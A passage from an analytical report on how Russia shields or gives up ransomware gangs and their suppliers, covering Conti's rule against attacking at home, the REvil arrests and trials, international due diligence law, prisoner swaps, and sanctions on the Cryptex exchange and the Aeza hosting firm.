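The alleged political patron is Vladimir Plotnikov, a member of the lower house of parliament from Perm. A single researcher, whom Recorded Future does not name, claimed that Plotnikov had taken several private flights to Dubai with Conti members. Recorded Future infers that he was probably protecting those who flew with him, but the flights, if they happened, would show only that they knew each other.

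Computing's *Whistleblower unmasks ransomware leaders* reports that an anonymous leaker called GangExposed has also claimed that Conti's leaders moved to Dubai in 2020. GangExposed had access to a stolen FSB database of border crossings, according to ITPro. The story about Plotnikov may come from the same material, so the two accounts should not count as independent.

No official in these exchanges promises safety in return for a particular job. Researchers infer a bargain because the gang did favors and the authorities were lenient. Nershi and Grossman call the relationship "loose ties", in which the gang ran its own business and occasionally helped the state. The state probably co-opted Stern and Professor, but it seems only to have tolerated most of the staff, who had no role in helping it.

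### The home-target rule

Only a few senior members did favors for the state, but the whole gang had to follow the home-target rule, the understanding that protected criminals do not attack victims in the host state or its allies. Trellix found that Conti staff were terrified whenever a Russian company appeared on their victim list. They also had a "stop" on attacking China.

Developers often write the rule into the software. Nershi and Grossman reproduce a list of 17 keyboard languages that one malware program checked for before it ran. If the victim had installed any of them, the program exited without doing damage. The list covers Russian, Tatar, the main languages of the other former Soviet republics outside the Baltic, and Syrian Arabic. Russia had fought Ukraine and Georgia, but their languages are on the list, so it matches the post-Soviet bloc of the 1990s better than Russia's current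 partners.

A computer's keyboard settings are only a rough guide to its location, and code that spares certain countries can also help investigators. In August 2021 Professor was furious that somebody had put Trickbot's module for avoiding former Soviet countries into a newer ransomware, Diavol. Security researchers used the module to link Diavol to Trickbot.

Criminal forums help enforce the rule. Oleg Bondarenko of Mandiant told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) that some of them ban accounts that talk of targeting Russian-speaking countries. In 2021 two major forums, Exploit and XSS, banned all discussion of ransomware, according to Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 2.0* (2023). Gangs had recently attacked several large American companies, and the forums were probably reacting to American pressure on Moscow. Hackers kept selling network access and stolen data there, which kept ransomware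 gangs supplied.

Gangs sometimes break the rule. In October 2023 Black Basta attacked a South Korean maker of car parts, and many of the affected computers allegedly belonged to the company's Russian office. Members decided to go ahead anyway, according to Communications of the ACM.

Since May 2024, Recorded Future has also seen ransomware operators forbid attacks on the BRICS countries, which include Russia, China, India, Brazil, South Africa, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The company interprets this as a way to avoid trouble with states that Russia considers friendly. It cites no order from Moscow, so the gangs may have widened the rule themselves as a precaution. The exemption is not universal, since LockBit listed more victims in Brazil in early 2026 than before.

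### Do Russian gangs time their attacks to suit Moscow?

The home-target rule determines whom the gangs avoid. Nershi and Grossman, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, tested whether Russian interests also affect whom the gangs attack and when. They collected the names of 4,194 victims that 55 gangs had posted on leak sites between May 2019 and May 2022. They classed eight of the gangs, which had posted 1,910 of the victims, as based in Russia. The other 47 were based elsewhere or had no known origin, so some may also have been Russian.

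The researchers then counted daily attacks in the six countries with the most victims: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Five of these held a national election between February 2020 and April 2022. The researchers compared the months before an election with other times, using a model that allowed for differences between countries and changes from month to month.

| Time before the election | Extra daily attacks, Russia-based gangs | Extra daily attacks, other gangs |
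|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.27 | 0.21 (not statistically significant) |
| Two months | 0.41 | 0.22 (not statistically significant) |
| Three months | 0.42 | 0.17 (not statistically significant) |

The paper's text describes these figures as percentage increases in the chance of an attack, but the model measures the number of attacks. An increase of 0.27 therefore means about one more attack every four days. In a test of only whether a country suffered at least one attack on a given day, the chance rose by 7 to 10 percentage points for the Russia-based gangs and by 1 to 5 points for the others, which was again not significant.

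The contrast between the two sets of gangs is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. In the last month before an election, the two estimates are close, and the main difference is that the one for the other gangs is less certain. The sample is also small. The Canadian and German elections were six days apart, and the Italian one was for president, whom members of parliament and regional delegates elect rather than the public. Over half of the victims were American, so the 2020 presidential election may account for much of the result.

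It is also hard to say what the gangs would have been trying to achieve. Attacks on government bodies rose only slightly before elections, and combined attacks on the media, finance, energy and utilities fell. Most of the overall rise was in attacks on ordinary companies. Nershi and Grossman tentatively suggest that hackers who break into networks for the state before an election reuse the same methods to make money. They found no significant difference in victims' assets, although they had predicted that Russia-based gangs would attack richer companies because state support gave the gangs more resources.

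Stanford Internet Observatory's *New Paper* summarizes the main follow-up, a later version from the same project in which the rise is significant one and two months before an election. It adds that companies that left Russia or suspended business there after the invasion were more likely to be attacked in the following months. Total daily attacks fell after the invasion, and the team thinks this may be because Russia enlisted ransomware hackers against Ukraine. Conti's troubles in the same months could explain some of the decline.

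No one seems to have independently replicated the election result. In January 2025, The Republic of Agora (2025) noted that no prominent journal of strategic studies or international relations had yet published an article focused on ransomware. The election pattern is best treated as a lead, and it adds little to what the chats show about the favors Conti did for the state.

### Conti declares for Russia and falls apart

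Conti was in trouble before it took sides in the war. On February 21, 2022, staff learned from a message that the boss had gone into hiding and that the gang could not pay everyone's salary. CyberScoop's *A look inside Russian cybercrime syndicate TrickBot reveals an organized, potent adversary* quotes part of the message, which blamed "too many leaks". Managers asked staff to take two or three months off.

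Four days later the gang declared its "full support of Russian government" and threatened to attack the critical infrastructure of Russia's enemies. Within hours it issued a milder statement that condemned the war and denied an alliance with any government, but still promised to retaliate against "Western warmongers". Other gangs stayed neutral. According to Recorded Future, LockBit announced that its members were apolitical and that for them "it is just business". Neutrality made commercial sense for gangs that had both Russian and Ukrainian members and relied on payments from the West.

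Conti kept operating for a time after the leak. In April its ransomware hit more than 20 government institutions in Costa Rica, according to Red Hot Cyber. The United States offered a reward of up to $15 million in May, and the brand disappeared that year. Some of its members remained active. Chainalysis found that Stern's cryptocurrency wallets had transacted with addresses linked to the ransomware operations Quantum, Karakurt, Diavol and Royal after Conti's end, cryptonewz (2023) reports.

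The Russian state could keep Conti's leaders out of court, but it could do little about a hostile insider or hacker who had their chat logs. Conti lost its brand because of the leak, but its members were free to join other gangs and take their money with them.

### Germany names Stern

In May 2025, German police identified Stern as Vitaly Kovalev, a 36-year-old Russian, during Operation Endgame, a series of international police operations. They suspect him of founding Trickbot, and Interpol issued a notice for him, BleepingComputer reported. At the time of the 2023 sanctions, authorities believed he was only a senior member, according to SecurityWeek's *Alleged Conti, TrickBot Gang Leader Unmasked*. GangExposed had named him as Stern before the German police confirmed it.

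It is unclear who used the alias Bentley. The Americans had linked it to Kovalev based on activity in 2009 and 2010. Nisos traced the Bentley of the Trickbot chats to another man, Maksim Galochkin, but allowed that both men may have used the name at different times. This affects the evidence of FSB ties, because a malware developer claimed in the Black Basta chats that Bentley was linked to the FSB. Recorded Future takes this to be about Kovalev, but the developer may have meant Galochkin.

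As of September 2025, Recorded Future had seen no Russian police action against Kovalev, or against Galochkin and two other men on the European Union's most-wanted list, one of them the alleged Mango. The company attributes this to protection by politicians and the security services. But Russian police don't always publicize what they do. The Black Basta chats mention detentions of Conti members that the Russian and English-language press do not seem to have reported, and at least one of those members was soon free again.

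The police did publicly act against at least one Trickbot member. In May 2024 Germany put Fyodor Andreev on its wanted list under the alias Angelo, the name of the employee who had credited Stern with keeping them all safe. Two months later, Russian media reported his arrest.

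## REvil: the American attempt to make Russia act

Angelo thought Stern had saved his colleagues from arrest by the FSB. On January 14, 2022, the agency detained 14 people whom it accused of working for REvil, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang that had extorted hundreds of millions of dollars. The American president had spent the previous seven months asking Russia to act against gangs on its territory. Sanctions and leaks weaken a gang without the host state's help, but here the United States was asking the host state to make arrests.

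### Colonial Pipeline, Geneva and Kaseya

In May 2021 hackers using ransomware from the DarkSide gang attacked Colonial Pipeline, whose line from Texas to New Jersey carries nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. The company shut the line down and fuel ran short. *Biden tells Putin Russia must crack down on cybercriminals* (Miller and Tucker, 2021) reports that the company paid about $4.4 million in ransom and that American investigators later recovered much of it. The security journalist Brian Krebs (Krebs on Security, 2022) describes the attackers as REvil associates working with DarkSide.

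Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin met in Geneva on June 16. According to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Press Conference* (2021), Biden gave Putin a list of the 16 sectors that American policy defines as critical infrastructure, from energy to water, and said they should be off limits to any attack. He also said that responsible countries must act against ransomware criminals on their territory. That demand covered ransomware against any victim, whereas the list alone could seem to permit attacks on everything outside it.

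Biden asked Putin how he would feel if ransomware hit the pipelines from Russia's oil fields, and said Putin replied that it would matter. Biden told reporters that if Russia broke the basic rules, "we will respond with cyber". S&P Global (2021) reported that Putin denied his government had any part in the Colonial attack. Biden did not accuse it of taking part and said he didn't think the Russians had planned the attack, so his complaint was that Russia tolerated the criminals. He would judge success by whether Russia now acted against them, and he expected to know within six months to a year.

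Less than three weeks later, REvil attacked Kaseya, a Florida company whose software other firms use to manage their customers' computers remotely. The attack spread through those firms to as many as 1,500 businesses, according to Fortune (2021). Biden called Putin on July 9 and told reporters that he expected Russia to act even against gangs it did not sponsor, "if we give them enough information to act on who that is". In its account of the call, the Kremlin said that American agencies had made no requests in the past month.

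### What a host state owes other countries

The argument about requests matters because the legal duty behind Biden's demand depends on what the host state knows. The International Court of Justice set out this duty in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. The court did not establish who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. It ruled that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Lawyers use the term "due diligence" for the duty to take reasonable steps against such harm.

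The court also held that a victim could rely on circumstantial evidence to prove a government's knowledge, because a foreign victim cannot go in and investigate. Control of a territory does not by itself show that a government knows everything that happens there. In Albania's case, the judges pointed to its close watch on the strait. The argument that Moscow must know about its gangs because Russian surveillance is so extensive uses much the same reasoning.

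In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including Russia and the United States, agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for "internationally wrongful acts" committed with information technology. A second group explained in May 2021, between the Colonial attack and the Geneva summit, that a government notified in good faith of such an act should take whatever reasonable steps it can. The government need not monitor all the traffic on its networks, and it isn't to blame for an attack merely because the attack came from its territory.

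Governments disagree about whether any of this binds them. The experts called their norms voluntary. France, Germany and the Netherlands hold that the *Corfu Channel* duty is general law and applies to computers as well as sea mines. Unwritten international law forms when enough states behave as if they were bound by a rule, and Britain and Israel doubt that enough have done so online. The United States had not endorsed a binding rule when Biden made his demand. In October 2021 it sponsored a UN resolution with Russia that again described the norms as voluntary and non-binding, but allowed that binding ones might follow. PIR Center's *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* (2024), an account from a Moscow think tank, notes that Russia had long wanted binding rules.

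One reason for caution is that a binding due diligence rule would let a victim state take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts that international law allows in response to a breach. The victim could take them against a host state for failing to stop an attack, without having to prove that the host state ordered it. Countries with large data centers have reason to worry about this because foreign hackers often route attacks through them.

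The 2015 norm is also hard to apply to private gangs because it concerns internationally wrongful acts, which, strictly speaking, are acts of states. A gang that locks a hospital's files commits a crime, but the norm may not cover it unless the gang's conduct counts as a government's. The *Corfu Channel* duty is broader, though lawyers disagree about which rights of the victim's country a ransomware attack violates. The norm may not cover a rogue AI's acts either, since no state would be directing it.

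The UN cybercrime convention grew out of a Russian proposal, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. Russia signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. The convention binds the countries that ratify it to make hacking and the laundering of its proceeds crimes, keep a contact point open around the clock, and help each other collect electronic evidence.

The convention's clause closest to Biden's demand covers suspects whom a country will not extradite because they are its citizens. If the country seeking extradition asks, the host state must refer the case to its own prosecutors. Russia can already try such suspects under its own law, and the convention would require it to at least consider doing so. But the prosecutors still decide whether to bring charges, and a government may refuse to share evidence if it believes sharing it would harm its sovereignty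 or security. A state whose intelligence services found its hackers useful could easily claim such harm.

Critics of the convention worry more that governments can use it to request electronic evidence about any crime that carries at least four years in prison, because some countries punish dissent that severely. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider negotiating an additional protocol. In *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, Propp (2026) regards this as another chance for Russia to advance its efforts to control information.

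### The expert talks and the arrests

In Geneva, the two presidents assigned the details to teams of experts led by Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, and Anne Neuberger, an American deputy national security adviser. By September 2021, according to PIR Center, the two countries were again using their 1999 treaty on legal assistance in criminal cases, after years of barely using it. They also revived a communication line between their national computer emergency teams and exchanged lists of critical infrastructure.

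This was their third attempt in a decade. A working group set up in 2013 met once before the United States froze it over the conflict in Ukraine. Donald Trump and Putin agreed on another in 2017, but Trump dropped the idea within days after criticism in Congress.

PIR Center writes that American material allowed the Russian authorities to start acting against Evil Corp, Trickbot and REvil. In the autumn, investigators from several other countries hacked REvil's systems and forced it offline. Polish police arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian whom American prosecutors accused of the Kaseya attack. In November, Europol announced that police had arrested seven REvil affiliates since February.

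In the January raids the FSB and the interior ministry searched about 25 addresses and seized 426 million rubles, $600,000, €500,000 and 20 expensive cars. The FSB said it had acted on an American appeal that named the gang's leader. RFE/RL's *U.S. Welcomes Russia's Arrest Of Alleged Hackers* reported that two of the 14 people detained, Andrei Bessonov and Roman Muromsky, were suspected of the Kaseya attack. In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022), an American official said that another detainee was the person responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline. Nobody expected Russia to extradite its citizens, and the official said the United States expected Russia to prosecute them itself.

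### Why Russia arrested REvil's members

The White House official attributed the arrests to diplomacy through the channel the presidents had set up and said that, in the American view, they had nothing to do with Ukraine. The dates fit this account reasonably well. Legal assistance had resumed by September, and the four months between then and the arrests are a plausible length for an investigation.

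Others pointed to the 100,000 Russian troops near the Ukrainian border. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called the arrests "ransomware diplomacy". He thought Moscow was offering to keep cooperating on ransomware if the United States held back from severe sanctions over an invasion. Some observers told Nextgov (*Biden Official Credits Diplomacy With Russia for Arrest of Colonial Pipeline Hacker*, 2022) that Russia could have made the arrests months earlier. Russia did try to build on the arrests, and Khramov said afterwards that it had sent the White House proposals for jointly protecting both countries' infrastructure. But no document shows an offer that linked ransomware to Ukraine, and the American official acknowledged that they were not speaking "for the Kremlin's motives".

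Neither account explains why Russia chose REvil. The United States had reportedly sent Russia material on Evil Corp and Trickbot too, but their leaders stayed free. Evil Corp had Benderskiy, and Stern had his source inside the government. There is no comparable evidence that anyone was protecting REvil. REvil was also already offline, so Russia gave up little by arresting its members. Similarly, Recorded Future thinks that in several Russian cybercrime cases the suspects were worth less to the state than relief from Western pressure.

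Tom Kellerman of the software company VMware doubted that the people arrested were the gang's senior leaders. He also speculated to CyberScoop that REvil might have hit targets inside Russia, which would have broken the rule against attacking at home. Nobody has produced evidence of such an attack, and the Russian charges did not mention one.

These explanations can all be partly right. American information could have made the case possible, the lack of a protector could have made REvil the easiest gang to give up, and the confrontation over Ukraine could have decided the date. The explanation for the choice of gang has the best evidence, because Conti's internal chats show how another gang on the American list escaped. The timing is much harder to explain, since it fits both a finished investigation and a signal.

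### The trials after the talks ended

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, six weeks after the arrests. In April Khramov said the White House had notified Russia that the US was leaving the talks and closing the channel (TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*). The US National Security Council confirmed that the group holding the talks had not met since the invasion.

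Russian officials then blamed the Americans for the weakness of the case. By May, according to CyberScoop's *REvil prosecutions reach a 'dead end,' Russian media reports*, prosecutors could accuse the suspects only of buying goods online with card details stolen from two Mexicans living in the United States. One defense lawyer suggested releasing the men to work for the Russian security services against Ukrainian hackers. Another asked Khramov to help get the case dropped, but his staff replied that he would not interfere.

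Oleg Shakirov, a Russian cyber policy specialist, said the complaint about missing evidence "might look like an excuse" but was not surprising, because the victims were abroad. The United States had certainly passed on information about individuals, including people it suspected of attacking its infrastructure. But this information may not have included evidence that Russian prosecutors could use in court, such as computer records or statements from victims. The American government has not said how much such evidence it supplied.

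The original charge was illegal circulation of means of payment, under Article 187 of the Russian criminal code, MSSP Alert reported. Eight of the 14 people detained eventually stood trial, in two groups:

| Defendant | Verdict | Sentence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artem Zayets | October 2024 | 4.5 years | Penal colony |
| Alexey Malozemov | October 2024 | 5 years | Penal colony |
| Ruslan Khansvyarov | October 2024 | 5.5 years | Penal colony |
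| Daniil Puzyrevsky | October 2024 | 6 years | Penal colony |
| Andrei Bessonov, Mikhail Golovachuk, Dmitry Korotayev, Roman Muromsky | June 2025 | 5 years each | Released for time served |

A military court in St. Petersburg sentenced the first four, according to The Record's *Four REvil members sentenced to more than four years in prison*. Security Affairs, citing Russian court coverage, reported that the court also convicted Puzyrevsky and Khansvyarov of using and distributing malicious programs. The four men in the second group were convicted of financial fraud and computer crimes against mainly American victims, according to CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members*. None of the reported convictions were for the attacks on Colonial Pipeline or Kaseya.

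Recorded Future says the men received suspended sentences and dates the arrests to 2023. Court reporting contradicts both claims. A suspended sentence would have spared the men prison, but the second group had been in custody for about three years and five months. Russian law counts each day of pretrial detention as a day and a half in an ordinary penal colony, so their time in custody counted as slightly more than five years. The company may have confused the REvil case with the older RBS WorldPay case, which it cites as a parallel and in which Russian courts did suspend the hackers' sentences. Its date may come from a separate REvil-related arrest in November 2023, which members of Black Basta discussed in their leaked chats.

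The evidence better supports Recorded Future's broader point that Russian courts punish hackers more lightly than American courts do. Poland extradited Vasinskyi, and in May 2024 an American court sentenced him to 13 years and seven months. Bessonov and Muromsky, suspected of the same attack on Kaseya, were free a year later. Still, years in a Russian jail are a real punishment, and the detentions continued long after the invasion had ended any hope of an American concession. If Russia had wanted only a gesture, it could have quietly released the men in 2022, when their lawyers were giving it reasons to do so.

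Biden got some of what he asked for. Russia arrested people on information from his government and imprisoned at least eight of them. But it did this only once, after the gang had already collapsed, and the charges left out the attacks Biden had complained about. Russian police later arrested money launderers and hosting executives too, but by then the US-Russian channel on cybercrime had closed.

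### Hackers in prisoner exchanges

Russia has made some effort to recover a few cybercriminals caught by other countries. In August 2024, Russia and Belarus freed 16 prisoners, including the American journalist Evan Gershkovich, in exchange for eight Russians held in the West. Two of the eight, Roman Seleznev and Vladislav Klyushin, were cybercriminals.

Seleznev, the son of a Russian member of parliament, had stolen card numbers from the payment systems of American businesses. American agents seized him in the Maldives in 2014, and he was serving a 27-year sentence. Klyushin, who owned a Moscow technology company that worked for the Russian government, had received nine years for a scheme that made about $93 million by trading on companies' stolen earnings reports. One of his alleged partners was a former GRU officer whom American prosecutors had also charged with hacking during the 2016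 election.

In a prisoner swap in February 2025, the United States returned Alexander Vinnik to Russia, and Russia freed Marc Fogel, an American teacher it had imprisoned for bringing medical cannabis into the country. Vinnik had pleaded guilty to a money laundering conspiracy involving BTC-e, a cryptocurrency exchange popular with criminals.

Recorded Future concludes that high-value cybercriminals serve Russia as political assets. In these exchanges they were also assets for the United States, because it held them and Russia wanted them back. But it is unclear how much Russia wanted them for their skills. Its main demand in 2024 was the release of Vadim Krasikov, who had murdered a Chechen exile in Berlin for the Russian state, and the two hackers may have been added to that deal. Seleznev and Klyushin were also unusually well connected, so their return is weak evidence of what Moscow would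 do for an ordinary affiliate.

Exchanges also reduce the time a protected hacker can expect to spend in prison if caught abroad. Seleznev served ten years of his 27-year sentence. And they give Russia a reason to arrest foreigners it can trade, so arresting a hacker in the Maldives or Switzerland may lead Russia to imprison someone else.

A suspect can even go home before the United States can try them. In January 2026, France released Daniil Kasatkin, a Russian basketball player whom American prosecutors accused of negotiating ransoms for a gang, and Russia freed the French researcher Laurent Vinatier. Kasatkin had denied the accusation and was fighting extradition.

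Washington and Moscow have also kept freeing prisoners, but there was no known exchange of hackers between them in 2026. In August, Putin pardoned Robert Gilman, a former US Marine (The Moscow Times, *Putin Pardons Former U.S. Marine Imprisoned in Russia*, 2026). In October, he freed Stephen Hubbard, a retired American teacher. Some people linked Hubbard's release to that of a Russian war blogger detained in Montenegro, whom the United States accuses of election interference, but both governments denied a swap (The Moscow Times, *Russia, U.S. Deny That American Hubbard Was Released in Exchange for Russian*, 2026).

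The ransomware talks have not visibly resumed. Khramov said in December 2025 that cooperation could restart under the 1999 treaty if Washington wanted it, according to Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025). In May 2026 Russia suspended its dialogue with the United States on nuclear arms and strategic stability, another subject of the Geneva summit (Aris, 2026, *Moscow has closed the Ukraine ceasefire dialogue with the US*).

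American prosecutors continue to obtain suspects from third countries. *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reported that Cyprus, Georgia and Thailand each extradited a Russian accused of cybercrime to the United States between June and September 2026. Such arrests are still relatively rare, according to Eckel's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand*. Eckel's subject, Denis Obrezko, is a former FSB employee who faces ten years in an American prison. Given his background, Moscow might well ask for him in the next prisoner exchange.

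## Cryptex and Aeza: the services Russia gave up

Russia's most prominent cybercrime arrests of 2024 and 2025 targeted Cryptex, which turned cryptocurrency into cash for criminals, and Aeza, which rented them servers. Both businesses were running and had plenty of customers, whereas REvil was already offline when police arrested its members. Recorded Future argues that the choice of targets reflects a policy of shielding criminals who are useful to Russia's intelligence services, such as Conti's leaders, and treating many of the people who only handle money or servers as expendable.

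### Operation Endgame and the suppliers

France, Germany and the Netherlands led the first round of Operation Endgame in May 2024. *Operation Endgame Takes Down Droppers* (Riehle, 2024) reports that police arrested four people and took more than 100 servers offline over three days. A dropper is a small program that gets into a computer and then installs other malware. The Record's *Over 100 malware servers shut down in 'largest ever' operation against botnets* linked the targeted malware to at least 15 ransomware groups, including Conti, REvil and Black Basta.

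Police targeted enablers because of those links. When a gang is broken up, its affiliates can join another, as many of LockBit's did, but breaking up a supplier forces every gang that relied on it to find a replacement. The British government made the same argument in 2025, saying that action against hosting companies "can disrupt hundreds or thousands of criminals simultaneously" (Computer Weekly's *UK government sanctions target Russian cyber crime network Zservers*). Suppliers also tend to have servers and internet domains abroad, where foreign police can seize them.

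The suppliers found replacements. The second round of Operation Endgame, in May 2025, targeted new malware and successors to the groups that police had shut down a year earlier. By then the operation had seized a total of €21.2 million, according to Albanian Daily News' *Operation ENDGAME Strikes Again*. Police also published videos to frighten the criminals into coming forward with information.

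### Cryptex and the Russian raids six days later

In September 2024 the operation shifted its focus to combating money laundering. The main target was Sergey Ivanov, a Russian whom the American authorities accuse of laundering hundreds of millions of dollars for criminals over about 20 years. They tied him to the exchanges Cryptex and PM2BTC, and to UAPS, a payment system that served shops selling stolen card details.

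On September 26 the US Treasury sanctioned Ivanov and Cryptex. Its *Treasury Takes Coordinated Actions Against Illicit Russian Virtual Currency Exchanges* reports that Cryptex received more than $51.2 million from ransomware. FinCEN found that nearly half of PM2BTC's exchange activity had links to crime, and barred American financial institutions from certain transfers involving the service. American and Dutch agencies seized the services' domains and servers. Prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Ivanov, and the State Department offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction.

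On October 2, Russia's Investigative Committee announced its own case against Cryptex and UAPS. The committee handles serious crimes and is separate from the police and the FSB. The Record's *Russia arrests nearly 100 with suspected ties to sanctioned crypto exchange* reported that officers had carried out 148 searches and brought 96 suspects to Moscow. They seized 1.5 billion rubles (about $16 million) and said the suspects owned helicopters and a Tesla Cybertruck. The committee said the services handled 112 billion rubles in 2023 and kept 3.7 billion, about 3%.

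In the six days between the two announcements, investigators would have had to identify 96 people, find their addresses and organize searches across 14 regions (a number given in Digital Watch's *Russia opens criminal case against Cryptex founders*). They also had a figure for a full year of the network's turnover. Recorded Future considers this impractical for a case started from scratch and concludes that the authorities had probably been tracking Cryptex for some time. A user of a criminal forum came to the same conclusion.

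ForkLog's *Cryptex Exchange Defendants Placed Under House Arrest* (2024) reports that the Russian investigators alleged that Alexander Tereshchenko, not Ivanov, was the network's mastermind, which suggests that they were not just copying the American indictment.

If the case was ready, the Western action probably determined when Russia used it. Recorded Future thinks Russia was holding the case in reserve and used it when foreign pressure rose. But an investigator with no interest in diplomacy would also have had to hurry, because the American and Dutch seizure of the servers alerted the suspects, who could then destroy records or leave the country.

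By December 2024, Ivanov was in pretrial detention and at least two other defendants were under house arrest, but similar businesses were still operating. That month, Krebs on Security's *How Cryptocurrency Turns to Cash in Russian Banks* (2024) reported that the investigator Richard Sanders had found at least 56 exchanges where Russian speakers could anonymously swap cryptocurrency for money in accounts at Russia's largest banks.

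### How bulletproof hosting works as a business

Some bulletproof hosts advertise openly to criminals. Virtualine offered its services for "all illegal/black hat activities" and boasted that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists" (Martin, 2026, *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*). It traded under at least five other names.

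Every server needs an IP address, the number other computers use to find it. Companies hold these addresses in large blocks and can lease them out separately from the machines. A bulletproof host needs a steady supply of new ones because other networks block addresses they have linked to attacks.

Resellers, who sublet servers, slow the police down and give the host an excuse. The host can forward a complaint to the reseller and say it never dealt with the criminal.

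Front companies lease the IP addresses and sign contracts with the bigger networks that carry the host's traffic. A small British company attracts less suspicion than a Russian one that advertises on criminal forums. If a government sanctions the front company, the host can transfer the addresses to a new one, perhaps without moving any servers. The arrangement works the same way whether the customer runs a ransomware portal, a fake news site or, with the right chips, a copy of an AI model.

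### Aeza and the drug market

Aeza, which started in St. Petersburg in 2021, used all of these methods. Its British branch leased IP addresses to the operators of Meduza, a program that steals passwords, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*. Aeza also hosted the BianLian ransomware gang.

The pro-Kremlin campaign Doppelgänger also used Aeza's servers. It published fake articles on copies of websites such as Der Spiegel's and The Guardian's. Aeza's office was in a building that had housed businesses of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, but nobody has found a direct link between him and Aeza.

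Having such customers did not protect Aeza from the Russian police, who raided its office at the start of April 2025 and arrested its co-founders, Yuri Bozoyan and Arseny Penzev. The case concerned BlackSprut, an online market that sold drugs to Russians. Antoniuk's *Russia arrests CEO of tech company linked to Doppelgänger disinformation campaign* reports that an undercover officer had bought just over four grams of mephedrone, a stimulant, and that the authorities had reportedly dismantled part of the operation in February. The charges were drug trafficking and taking part in a criminal group, and did not cover the attacks on foreigners.

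Penzev had earlier blamed a reseller. BlackSprut was the reseller's client, he told Czech journalists, and Aeza ended the contract after receiving many complaints.

The authorities had been slow to act. *From Darknet to Disinfo* (Vejnbender, 2025) reports that an electronic billboard in Moscow openly advertised BlackSprut in February 2023. The arrests did not close the market, which took in $1.85 billion between January and September 2025.

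Aeza stayed open too. Igor Knyazev, who owned a third of the company, ran it while his partners were in custody. But many criminal customers lost confidence. They complained of downtime and frozen payments. One forum banned Aeza for "scamming", and rival Russian hosts advertised "refugee services" to its clients.

### Moving addresses to Serbia and Britain

The United States sanctioned Aeza on July 1, 2025, three months after the Russian arrests. The security company Silent Push then detected Aeza's IP addresses moving to other networks, some to Smart Digital Ideas, a Serbian company, and some to Hypercore, a British one. Aeza continued to take payments through Russian systems such as the Mir card network. It could therefore present itself to foreign networks under new names while keeping its income out of reach of American banks.

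In November the US Treasury sanctioned both companies, a third in Uzbekistan, and Aeza's new director, Maksim Makarov. It also named an employee it accused of setting up front companies and payment channels, according to Security Affairs' *Coordinated sanctions hit Russian bulletproof hosting providers enabling top ransomware Ops*. Britain sanctioned Aeza the same day for hosting the Social Design Agency, a Russian disinformation agency (UK government's *UK smashes Russian cybercrime networks responsible for attacks on UK businesses*). The European Union had taken no action by December, so Aeza could still operate there.

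The sanctions did not stop the business. In September 2026 the Russian site SecurityLab reported that a German politician owned the Serbian company (Antipov (2026), in *Немецкий политик оказался владельцем сербской фирмы, помогавшей Aeza Group обходить санкции*). A month later SecurityLab covered new research that found Aeza's infrastructure under new names, and reported that the infrastructure had grown from 6,400 addresses to 137,000 in four years (Antipov (2026), in *Семь бед — один ребрендинг*). Some of that growth must predate the sanctions, but Qurium, the Swedish non-profit that has tracked Aeza since its work for Doppelgänger, titled its announcement *AEZA infrastructure thrives despite sanctions*.

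### Zservers, Stark Industries and Media Land

Other hosts under Western sanctions have had less trouble at home.

| Host | Western action | Known Russian action | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeza | Sanctions, July and November 2025 | Founders arrested, April 2025 | Running under new names, October 2026 |
| Media Land | Sanctions, November 2025; indictment unsealed, July 2026 | None | Three accused living in St. Petersburg, July 2026 |
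| Zservers | Sanctions, February 2025 | None | Website still up, September 2025 |
| Stark Industries | Sanctions, 2025 | None | Partly moved to a Moscow host, September 2025 |

LockBit affiliates used Zservers. The sanctions also covered Zservers' British front company, XHOST. *Ending the Ransomware Scourge Requires Punishing Its Enablers* (2025), from the Washington research institute FDD, doubted that Zservers did much business with American banks, and thought the British sanctions might hurt it more than the American ones. Several criminals announced that Zservers had "died", but its website stayed online.

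Stark Industries reportedly cooperated with Western police during Operation Endgame. It was sanctioned anyway, but it had probably learned of the coming sanctions from press reports and had already moved some of its infrastructure to UFO Hosting in Moscow. Aeza, by contrast, had spread abroad to escape sanctions.

Media Land is the best comparison with Aeza because it is in the same city and the same business. Its head, Alexander Volosovik, has been active since at least 2010 and has worked with Evil Corp, LockBit and Black Basta, according to the UK government. American prosecutors charged him and two colleagues in 2024 and made the charges public in July 2026. They blame the hosting business for more than $62 million in losses (Law360, *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks*). They also say its customers included state-backed hackers as well as criminals (Сизов 2026,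 *США звинувачують російських «куленепробивних» веб-хостерів у кібератаках*). Volosovik's business is older than Aeza and has served more notorious gangs, yet there is no sign that the Russian authorities have moved against him.

### The FSB officer who sold protection

Russian criminals call an official who protects them a "roof". According to Krebs on Security (2024), a roof ignores the hacking and interferes if anyone makes an arrest. Grigory Tsaregorodtsev, who headed an FSB counterintelligence department in Perm, offered this service to a group that sold stolen American card details. He had discovered the group in 2016 and asked for a bribe, which came to $1.7 million.

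In February 2022, after the FBI alerted Russian police to the scheme, the interior ministry's computer crime unit arrested six of the hackers. Tsaregorodtsev failed to get them released, so they told investigators about him.

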